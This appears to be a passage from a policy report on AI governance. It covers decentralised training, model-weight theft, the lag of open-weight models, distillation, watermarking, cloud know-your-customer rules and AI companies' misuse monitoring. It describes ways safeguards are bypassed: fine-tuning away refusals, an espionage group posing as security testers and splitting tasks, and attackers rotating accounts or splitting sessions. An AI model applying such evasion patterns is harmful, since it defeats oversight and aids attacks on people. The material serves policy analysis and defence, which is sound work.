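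Later projects have set other records. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz reports training a model with 100 billion weights on chips in five American data centres. Macrocosmos, the company behind it, stopped after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens, so the run used roughly 700 times less compute than Covenant-72B. *Agora* (2026) is closer to the popular idea of decentralised training. Over 40 days, 330 contributors using mostly consumer chips trained a model with 8.6 billion weights at 63% of the efficiency of a data centre. The run used about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is tiny by current standards, but a regulator who lowered a threshold of 10^25 FLOP threefold every year to keep up with gains in training efficiency would reach that level in about five and a half years.

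The network that produced Covenant-72B has had trouble training larger models. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), it was preparing in April, after the original team had left, to train a model with a trillion weights. The model it released in August has 8.6 billion. Yet Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* lists an average score of 62% for the new model on 11 benchmarks, against 58% for Covenant-72B. At least in this network, better training has recently improved performance more than size has.

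Epoch AI calculated in December 2025 that the compute used in decentralised training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020 but was still about 1,000 times less than the largest models used. Compute for the largest models was growing fivefold a year, so decentralised runs would take about five and a half years to catch up if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and small companies can gather enough chips to catch up this decade.

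Decentralised training could reach legal compute thresholds sooner than it reaches the frontier, because the thresholds are fixed. If growth had continued at twentyfold a year from Covenant-72B, decentralised runs would pass 10^25 FLOP around March 2027 and 10^26 around the end of that year. Those dates now look too early, because there has been no larger decentralised run in the nine months since Covenant-72B. As a rough guide to what is possible, Epoch AI estimates that Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have completed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak capacity. That is enough to cross the EU threshold but well short of today's frontier.

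The more serious worry for a treaty is that a rich organisation could spread its training across many sites to avoid inspectors. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) found that distributed training could exceed every current legal threshold, though at a higher cost than training in one place.

Rahman nevertheless thinks that governments could regain the ability to detect dispersed training through chip registries, whistleblower programmes and short-notice inspections. Dispersed training is less efficient, so it needs more chips, and a registry covering most of the world's chips would make the extra ones harder to obtain unnoticed. Dispersed training also needs more people to buy, install and repair the equipment, and any of them might report it. Inspectors who found one site could use the evidence there to look for the others. The US Senate has passed a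 bill that would reward people who report illegal chip exports, and Rahman suggests a similar programme for unauthorised training.

This argument seems persuasive when applied to companies and private groups. Against governments, however, Rahman rates registries with location checks as only moderately effective and whistleblower programmes as weak. These ratings are one researcher's judgements, and no country has the full combination of measures in place.

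### Whether compute is still a point of control

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, rejects the whole approach. According to Ansari, Mueller sees AI compute as "just distributed computing", so governing it would mean controlling all distributed computing infrastructure, which is unrealistic at best. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature, and accepts that frontier training could become harder to detect within a decade if dispersed training keeps growing.

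The usual reply is that the most capable systems will still need the most hardware. Kryś and colleagues argue that the new training methods change how developers can use compute without reducing how much they need. Large companies can also adopt any method a decentralised project invents and apply it to far more chips. Similarly, a company that learns to train a model with a third of the compute can use the compute it saves to train a better one. Training compute for the largest models has still been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

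Both positions seem partly right. The reply shows that whoever has the most compute will probably stay ahead, which is the aim of export controls, but not that everyone behind them is harmless. A model that can help design a pandemic is just as dangerous after a better one exists, except to the extent that defenders can use the better one to protect people. Mueller's conclusion also goes further than the evidence. Covenant-72B needed specialised chips that a registry could list, and governments don't need to control every laptop while frontier training takes thousands of those chips. Mueller's description would become accurate if somebody could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer chip, an example Barnett gives.

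### How much warning monitoring could buy

If large runs keep reaching new capabilities first, monitoring them gives governments some time before hidden projects can reach the same capabilities. How much time depends on how far compute needs have to fall. The table shows how long it would take for the compute needed for a capability to fall from 10^26 FLOP to the EU threshold and to 10^24 FLOP. The 10^24 level is the limit in a proposed international agreement that Barnett and Rahman both discuss, and it is somewhat below the size of Marin's run.

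| Yearly efficiency gain | Where the rate comes from | Until it takes 10^25 FLOP | Until it takes 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | Close to the study of 231 models | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 1 year | 2 years |
| 50-fold | High end of Epoch AI's range | 7 months | 14 months |

Running a model for longer could shorten these periods. A hidden project limited to 10^24 FLOP of training could match a capability once it normally took 10^25 FLOP, by using more inference to make up for the smaller training run. With tenfold progress each year, that would cut the wait from two years to one. But the project would still have to learn the improved methods, collect the chips and finish the training, which could add months. About two years seems reasonable for planning, though one year or four would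 not be surprising.

Governments could gain more time by restricting research into more efficient training. Rahman assumes that such a treaty would slow software progress to 50% a year, in which case the fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP would take more than 11 years. Barnett thinks governments would need a restriction like this to hold AI development back for more than a few months, and suggests interviewing the fairly small number of researchers who can advance the frontier. But regulators would then have to police ideas as well as chips, which removes much of the appeal of regulating compute. The restriction would also become much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

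Governments may also find it hard to tell how much time they have left. Barnett warns that nobody can know beforehand what a model will be able to do, or how many untracked chips would be too many, so governments might not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it. They will have no time at all if the developer of the first dangerous model publishes its weights or lets someone steal them.

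Two years would be long enough to stockpile vaccines or repair critical software, but not to build the monitoring system from scratch. Ansari cites an estimate that self-reporting chips would take at least five and a half years to become widespread, so governments that wait for the first dangerous model before ordering them would probably get them too late.

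## What can be monitored once model weights spread?

The estimate of about two years' warning assumes that the developer of the first dangerous model keeps control of its weights. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost and without changing the original, whereas a chip can be in only one place. GLM-5.3, the model that built the $1,000 Firefox attacks, has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they take up 320 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Many ordinary businesses have a server with eight H100 chips, which has twice that much memory and so could run the model.

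Publishing weights is also permanent, because a developer can take down its download page but can't delete other people's copies. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that releasing the weights of a dangerously capable model creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

### Guarding the file

As long as a developer has the only copies, it can watch them closely. It can encrypt the file, allow only a few machines to decrypt it, require two employees to approve any transfer, and log every attempt to read it. It can also limit how fast data leaves those machines. A model with 3 trillion weights, about the size of the largest open-weight ones, takes up 3 terabytes at one byte per weight. With outgoing traffic limited to 1 megabyte a second, a thief would need about 35 days to send the file over the network, which would give security staff a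 chance to notice. (A service with millions of users has to send out a lot of text, so its limit would have to be higher, and an insider might simply carry out a drive.)

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, mostly at the research institute RAND, defines the five levels usually used to measure this kind of security. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer, according to Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote it. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, explains the levels by type of attacker. A company at level 1 can stop amateurs. Level 3 concerns organised cybercriminals and insiders, and level 5 is for a company that a state has made a priority target.

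Outsiders can't easily find out which security level a company has reached. The speaker in *Security* says this information isn't public and gives only a personal estimate. The speaker adds that some weights are still on researchers' own computers and laptops, though companies will probably confine them to data centres. Until recently, even a sincere claim to have reached level 5 would have been hard to check, because the first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared only in May 2026.

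A company that knows of no thefts of its model weights may have strong security or weak detection. SecurityWeek points out that skilled intruders can copy weights without altering the original file, so the owner may never know.

Protecting the weights also doesn't protect the methods used to train them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that some of these methods can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Chip monitoring is still useful after such a leak, because someone who steals a method has to train a model with it, which takes more compute than running stolen weights.

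### How far open models trail closed ones

Many weights spread because their developers publish them. Chinese companies such as Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek do this regularly, and Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026. Once defenders have seen a new ability in the best closed models, they can expect to face it in uncontrolled copies of published models a few months later. This lag matters for monitoring because it is roughly the time they have to prepare.

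Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap by looking up each open model's score on a common index:

lag = date the weights came out − date a closed model first reached that score.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. Ergo lagged by 175 days. The lags for earlier releases were between these, at 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B and 130 for DeepSeek-R1, so there is no obvious trend.

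After a release, an open model's lag behind closed models grows by one day every day until a better open model appears, so averages over time are longer than lags at release. Kimi's lag had reached 93 days by 3 December. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on how long a task models can complete. Mozilla also reports that the length of these tasks doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That seems unlikely, since open models improve quickly partly by imitating the closed models ahead of them.

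Estimates of how far open models lag depend heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers may have tuned their models to the public questions, or the questions may have been in the training data.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag in hacking are somewhat longer than Kimi's 64 days. In July, AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from an earlier six to ten. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its title on GLM-5.3. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a shorter gap for that model's predecessor. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it judged GLM-5.2, released in June, about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

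Open models may be further behind on long attacks. UK AISI and CAISI tested models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5.

### How much time the gap gives defenders

Defenders have already used one such head start. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 between four and five months after the announcement. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, say that models as capable as Mythos Preview have now arrived.

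Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that, as a precaution, Z.ai would hold back the model's weights for two weeks and let selected security partners use it first. The delay lengthened the head start by about a tenth.

Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they receive the fix, and GLM-5.3 exploited the delay between a fix and its delivery in the Firefox tests. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) explains that an attacker could have read files on a user's computer just by getting the user to load a malicious web page. So a head start of several months is useful only if software companies also get better at delivering updates.

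The two-year estimate is for a hidden project that can use only a hundredth of the original training compute. The estimate of a few months is for companies that publish weights, which don't have to hide and can use large clusters. The shorter estimate is the relevant one for misuse, and it leaves no time to set up new monitoring. Under the March text of the Chip Security Act, even basic location checks would take up to a year.

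The gap starts from a closed model's public release, but Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Inspectors who could test unreleased models would therefore get a longer warning than the public. This is a good reason to give them access to developers, even if they can do little about the copies that follow.

### Copying a model without its weights

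Distillation is part of the reason the gap is so short. It means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher a large number of questions and saves the answers. The student then learns to give those answers itself. If the student assigns probability q(y|x) to the teacher's answer y to question x, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

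loss = average of −log q(y|x).

The loss is zero if the student is certain to give every answer the teacher gave. The student's developer never needs the teacher's weights, so guarding them doesn't prevent distillation.

In September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American AI companies' models in violation of their terms. According to the agencies' report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the six have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They allegedly bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions among teams, and switched automatically to another route when blocked.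 The agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' strategy.

Some of the advisory's details are wrong. It says that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 a month later, long after R1. The accusation may still be broadly right, especially for later models, but the mistake is a reason not to rely on the advisory's details.

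The amounts also suggest that distillation can't replace the rest of training. Ten billion tokens would be less than 1% of the data used to train Covenant-72B, which is a modest model. A small set of excellent examples can matter a great deal late in training, but a company still needs a lot of compute to build the model that learns from them. Controls on chips and controls on distillation therefore reinforce each other.

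In the six companies' defense, distillation is a standard technique, and the American agencies themselves call it legitimate and useful. The agencies object to the scale, the evasion and the breach of terms of service.

Only the company hosting the teacher model and those reselling access to it can see distillation as it happens. The agencies recommend that companies look for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, and share what they find with each other, since a campaign may look harmless to each company separately. They also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This could be effective, but the company would also be giving worse answers to customers it wrongly suspected, without telling them.

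### Tracing copies

After a model's weights spread, investigators might still want to know whether a suspicious model is a copy. This is fairly easy to check if they have the file. An exact copy has the same cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single weight changes the hash, but investigators can then compare the weights directly, because a little further training leaves most of them close to their original values.

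Investigators who can only send the model questions need a fingerprint to identify it. For example, the developer could train the model to answer a secret nonsense question with a particular nonsense reply. Other models would almost never give that reply, so a service that does is probably running a copy. This could help a company catch a business selling access to its stolen model. It is much less useful against someone who runs the model on a private server that nobody else can query.

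A watermark is a pattern in the text a model produces. The software running the model might use a secret key to mark half of all possible words as favoured at each point in the text, and then choose favoured words slightly more often. An ordinary 200-word text would contain about 100 favoured words, and fewer than one in 50,000 such texts would contain 130 or more by chance.

Some text watermarks are added by the software that chooses a model's words. Whoever runs an open-weight model also runs that software and can switch the watermark off. Developers can try to build the watermark into the weights instead, but further training may weaken it, and so can rewriting the text. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) says that watermarks can't prevent misuse but do make it less anonymous. Even that seems optimistic for a published model, since a watermark would identify the model but not which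 of its many users was responsible.

Companies that host open models have customer accounts and can see requests, as the developers of closed models can. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, count at least 16 providers based outside China that offer DeepSeek's latest model, including Amazon. Hosting companies can therefore monitor many users of open models, but an attacker who wants to avoid notice can run a model on a rented or purchased server.

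### Do safeguards survive release?

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the models further. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which ten carefully designed examples compromised a model's safety training for less than $0.20. AISI reported in 2025 that a few dozen examples could remove safeguards within minutes, and that methods meant to prevent this were still inadequate.

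Attackers may not need to retrain the model. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on the safeguarded Claude models they tested. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks when UK AISI and CAISI asked it to.

Gomes points out that closed models have the same weakness if their developers let customers train them further. The cheap 2024 attack worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo as well as on a downloadable model. This is a fair objection to treating closed models as safe, but OpenAI could still inspect the customer's training examples, test the resulting model and close the account. No developer can do that for a model running on someone else's server.

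### Removing dangerous knowledge

A developer could instead try to make sure that the model never learns the dangerous skill. Then nobody has to watch the copies for it. Moonshot took this approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro and removed material related to cyberattacks from the training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the company's results on an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

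| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. The released model is therefore still far better at hacking than K3, the model it replaced. An attacker using the released model against two equally difficult targets would succeed against at least one about 96% of the time, compared with 99% without the cuts.

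The effect was probably small partly because hacking uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to improve. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more of the later training, and advertises its coding above all. Removing knowledge might work better for biology, where some of the dangerous information is specialised and has little use elsewhere.

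Someone could also restore Kimi's hacking skill with further training. According to Axios, Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's hacking by letting it practise in controlled environments. Doing the same with Kimi would take more expertise and compute than removing refusals, so the difficulty would stop some criminals but probably not a state. Moonshot's results don't show how much extra training would undo the data removal. An attacker can also download DeepSeek's model, which did better on Moonshot's own test, so data removal by one company gives little protection unless its competitors do the same.

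### Can restricting access make things worse?

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that limits on open-weight models may move risks somewhere less visible. Few countries have the chips to train advanced models. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the graphics chips that AI needs. For much of the world, downloading someone else's weights is the most practical way to have a model that doesn't depend on a foreign company. If governments block these downloads without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects users to turn to unofficial copies and to suppliers that regulators can't reach.

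The evidence for this shift is suggestive but indirect. Gomes cites chip smuggling and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or knew that their employees were using forbidden AI tools. These examples show that people get around restrictions, but not that restrictions reduce what a monitor can see. Monitors already cannot see what people do with open-weight models on their own machines.

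Gomes would rather keep weights available and build safeguards into chips, using designs such as FlexHEG. That could work only once such chips exist and have replaced most older ones.

A more convincing argument is that open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's head, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous models, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both points seem right, so the balance probably depends on the kind of attack. An organisation with good engineers can use an open model to find its own flaws first, but one that rarely updates its software gains little from it.

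An article in Lawfare goes further, calling the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and arguing that governments should focus on securing their systems. That may be true in the long run, but even a few months' delay has practical value, as the 10,000 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview suggest. A delay requires the cooperation of whoever would otherwise publish first, and several leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so an American ban on publishing weights wouldn't bind them. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The White House has set up a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of some closed models, but The Next Web reports that it doesn't yet cover open ones.

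## Can companies spot dangerous customers?

As long as a model runs only on a company's own servers, people can use it only through that company, which can see their requests and close their accounts. Developers who train on rented chips similarly depend on a cloud company. If they can work out who their customers really are, AI companies are well placed to notice misuse, and cloud companies are well placed to notice secret development.

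### What a cloud company would check

Banks have long had to verify their customers' identities. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a similar duty for cloud companies that rent out AI chips. A large customer would supply proof of incorporation, a registered address and a list of directors. It would also name its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it, and give their nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers. The cloud company would check these details against government registries and ask what the computing is for.

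It would then report customers who match a profile set by the government. Egan and Heim suggest warning signs such as unclear funding, heavy data traffic with a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than today's leading models need. They add that identity checks could stop an AI system that has escaped human control from renting chips for itself, because it would have no legal identity. (It might steal one, as criminals do.)

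Only customers above a compute threshold would face these checks. Heim and colleagues argue that this would place almost no privacy burden on ordinary consumers. But the checks would miss a criminal who rents eight chips to run an open-weight model. Egan and Heim accept that gap and leave it to other safeguards to handle dangerous models that need little compute.

### Counting chip-hours

A cloud company can tell how close a customer is to the threshold without reading any of the customer's data, because it already bills by the hour for each chip:

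compute used = chips × hours × 3,600 × operations per second per chip.

An H100 running at 40% of full speed performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a customer would reach 10^25 FLOP after roughly 7 million chip-hours. The company can't be sure how fast the chips are running. If it cautiously assumed full speed, it would count the customer as reaching the threshold after 2.8 million chip-hours.

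Egan and Heim would set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off any customer who reaches the threshold without passing the checks. A customer using 20,000 H100s would go from the 80% warning to the threshold in about three days, which leaves little time to investigate a chain of shell companies. But the cloud company should know much earlier, because an order this large costs tens of millions of dollars and usually involves negotiations with a sales team.

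A customer's total compute use includes failed experiments and other preparation as well as the final training run. Egan and Heim estimate that a developer may use two to four times as much compute as the final run needs, so a customer who has used 10^25 FLOP may have trained a model with only a quarter to half of that. The customer's stated purpose is harder to check, especially when confidential computing hides the work from the cloud company. Workload detectors might help.

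### Why cloud companies would have to compare notes

A customer could avoid the warnings by splitting its purchases. If it bought a third of the compute from each of three companies, none would see it reach even 50% of the threshold. Bank customers similarly broke up large cash transactions to avoid reports. Ansari considers know-your-customer checks straightforward at a single company and sees coordination between companies as the real difficulty.

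Shared records would solve part of this, but American antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other. Egan and Heim think official guidance or a new law could permit such sharing, and note that American regulators have already said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. The companies would need to match beneficial owners as well as business names, since a careful customer would use a different shell company each time.

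Splitting one training run between cloud companies also makes it less efficient, as with any training across distant sites. That would deter some commercial customers from doing it. A state or a large AI company could avoid the checks altogether by buying its own chips. Egan and Heim raise the possibility of making companies keep equivalent records of their in-house computing, but those companies would then be checking themselves.

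### American rules in late 2026

The United States has tried several times to make cloud companies identify their customers. President Trump ordered the Commerce Department in 2021 to write such a rule, mainly to combat hacking, according to Egan and Heim. Biden's 2023 order, which Trump later revoked, also required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes a bill introduced in June 2026 that would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to Commerce voluntarily. If companies need this permission, they probably have no general duty to report.

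Export rules are stricter. Selling advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary has required a licence since November 2023, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But Chinese companies could still rent the same chips from someone else. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed, the Singapore firm suspected of ties to China, may have sold them such remote access.

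Regulators addressed remote use twice in 2026, first in January with a BIS rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which covers exports of certain chips. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* explains that exporters must list the intended remote users with ties to China, Russia and six other places, and confirm that know-your-customer checks are in place.

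The second rule took effect on 19 November and applies worldwide. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies getting around chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. Data centres that already provide such access risk losing future chip supplies if they don't get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027.

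"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. At 40% of full speed, that many chips could complete 10^24 FLOP in under six weeks, or 10^25 in about 13 months. The rule therefore covers much smaller operations than the EU's training threshold. It adds together data centres linked to work as one, but a customer could apparently stay below the limit at each of several unconnected ones.

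The licence requirement depends on what the seller knows. Under American export law, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by not asking obvious questions. But a seller who asks sensible questions and is told convincing lies may not have violated the rule, so the rule works only as well as the checks on customers.

Stopping Chinese companies from renting chips could also make them harder to watch. Egan and Heim argued in 2023 against a complete ban on remote access, because a cloud company can see how much compute a customer uses and cut off access at any moment, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip. They expected a ban to push Chinese developers towards their own chips or other suppliers. The new rule requires licences rather than banning access, so it could preserve some visibility if BIS grants licences with reporting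 conditions. If BIS refuses nearly all of them, the effect will be close to that of a ban.

### How AI companies watch their users

Anthropic's classifiers automatically check users' requests and block some of them. Investigators examine suspicious accounts by looking at many conversations together. The company then bans the accounts it can link to the same user, shares information with the authorities or other AI companies where it thinks this is appropriate, and uses what it learned to improve the classifiers. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found them through both automated safeguards and investigations.

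A classifier can block a request before the user gets an answer, but an investigation often begins only after the user has had a good deal of help. This happened in the best-known case so far.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, while human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps.

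The attackers got past Claude's safety training by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms that were testing defences. They also broke the attacks into small technical tasks that each looked harmless on its own. Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity and spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them.

By then the group had broken into a handful of its targets. In one case, Claude logged in with stolen credentials, created a hidden account for later use, downloaded a database and sorted the contents by intelligence value. This took two to six hours. Anthropic also found signs that the group had handed its access to the victims' networks to other teams. Banning the Claude accounts would not have removed any such teams from those networks, so warning the victims was at least as important as the bans.

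Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took. It doesn't give a false-alarm rate either. The monitoring limited the damage somewhat, because the attackers lost their accounts, but it came too late to prevent the theft from organisations already breached.

Later attacks moved just as quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a criminal group that went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A monitor that needs a day to review an alarm would be too late to stop such an attack, even if the alarm was correct.

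Weapons development is slower, which gives investigators more time. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. It split the work across sessions so that no single session revealed the purpose. Classifiers blocked many of the requests, but not all of them. The cell test-fired a rocket and returned to Claude within hours to work out why the test had apparently failed. Anthropic found the cell through an internal investigation into suspected weapons work and banned it, but the cell had already built a simulator that runs without Claude.

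This case also shows that an AI company can sometimes watch the engineers in such programmes at work. Anthropic notes that governments and UN panels have usually had to piece together these programmes from recovered hardware and public sources. The company's observations are an unusually good source of warning if it shares them.

### One customer behind thousands of accounts

Banning an account does little if its owner can open another. Anthropic says that Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude and quickly switched to a second set when Anthropic banned the first. OpenAI has drawn attention to distillation since early 2025, according to Anthropic, and Google published a threat tracker on it in 2026, but all three compete with the companies they accuse.

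Anthropic also accuses Moonshot of secretly forwarding requests to Claude from customers who didn't know they were using it. Over ten days, almost 300,000 requests arrived through a network of 5,380 accounts. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, about what an ordinary user might send, so a monitor looking at one account at a time would see nothing odd about the volume.

Some attackers use other people's accounts. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacker spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think tanks entirely through stolen API keys, the passwords that let software use a model. The hacker's requests were mixed with those of the keys' owners, so even a perfect identity check would have identified innocent customers. Another group set up a fake verification site that sent visitors through a real identity check and then captured the verified session.

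One attacker who keeps returning with new accounts poses the same problem as many separate attackers. Even if monitoring stops 90% of attempts, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, and a higher chance if they learn from each ban. Identity checks help mainly by making each new attempt slower and more expensive.

### Why classifiers struggle with biology

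In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The researchers appeared to be civilians, but the application placed the work at a military institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

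Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down the relay networks and told the authorities. The platform's operator returned within days and changed the software to send biology questions to models with looser safeguards. The classifier had worked, but blocking the requests moved some of the research to companies that may have been watching less closely. Users can also move to open-weight models.

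Part of the platform's traffic also went through a service with "zero data retention", meaning nobody stores the content of the requests. Businesses have good reasons to want this, but it prevents investigators from reviewing the requests later.

Safeguards worked better in a second case, in which a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis. A company can limit what a user gains by restricting its best models, even if it fails to spot that user for weeks.

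Anthropic doesn't claim that these scientists meant any harm. Research on how a virus spreads can lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and may involve the same questions either way. In another case, a customer of an account reseller had Claude Opus 5 write a complete grant application in about an hour, for research on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The classifier allowed it because the project focused on weakening the virus.

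Two other projects, on venoms and toxins, went largely unblocked because the classifier is designed to stop novices from making known weapons of mass destruction. In these projects, experts were looking for new molecules that might become painkillers or poisons. A stricter classifier would have blocked them, but it would also have blocked a great deal of useful medical research. Anthropic concludes that no classifier can distinguish good intentions from bad in such technical work.

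### Letting verified users do more

Anthropic now thinks the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. People who can show who they are and where they work get wider access, and the company keeps enough data to notice misuse. Everyone else gets a model with strict filters. Claude Fable 5 already restricts a wide range of biological questions for general users, and Anthropic says that other companies have taken similar steps. In cybersecurity, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders.

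Restricting access to verified users makes false alarms more manageable. If 20,000 verified scientists had access and the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of them, investigators would have 200 people to contact, compared with a million if it wrongly flagged 1% of 100 million ordinary users. Investigators would also know each scientist's employer and field, so they could explain many alarms quickly. In cybersecurity, verification would let the company check who a customer is instead of relying on a claim typed into a chat. The 2025 espionage group might have found it much harder to pass as security testers if Anthropic had phoned their supposed employers.

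Verification still can't establish what someone intends. The bird flu researcher worked in a credible institution. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Such people would pass an interview without lying. Criminals can also have good reputations. One attacker claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted.

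Anthropic reports that criminals have also tried to reach restricted models through AI suppliers, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days while trying to get into an unreleased Claude model. Every attempt to reach the model failed, but the criminal had already stolen working keys from one supplier. A company that verifies its users therefore has to keep checking that the same people are using the accounts.

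### The cases nobody found

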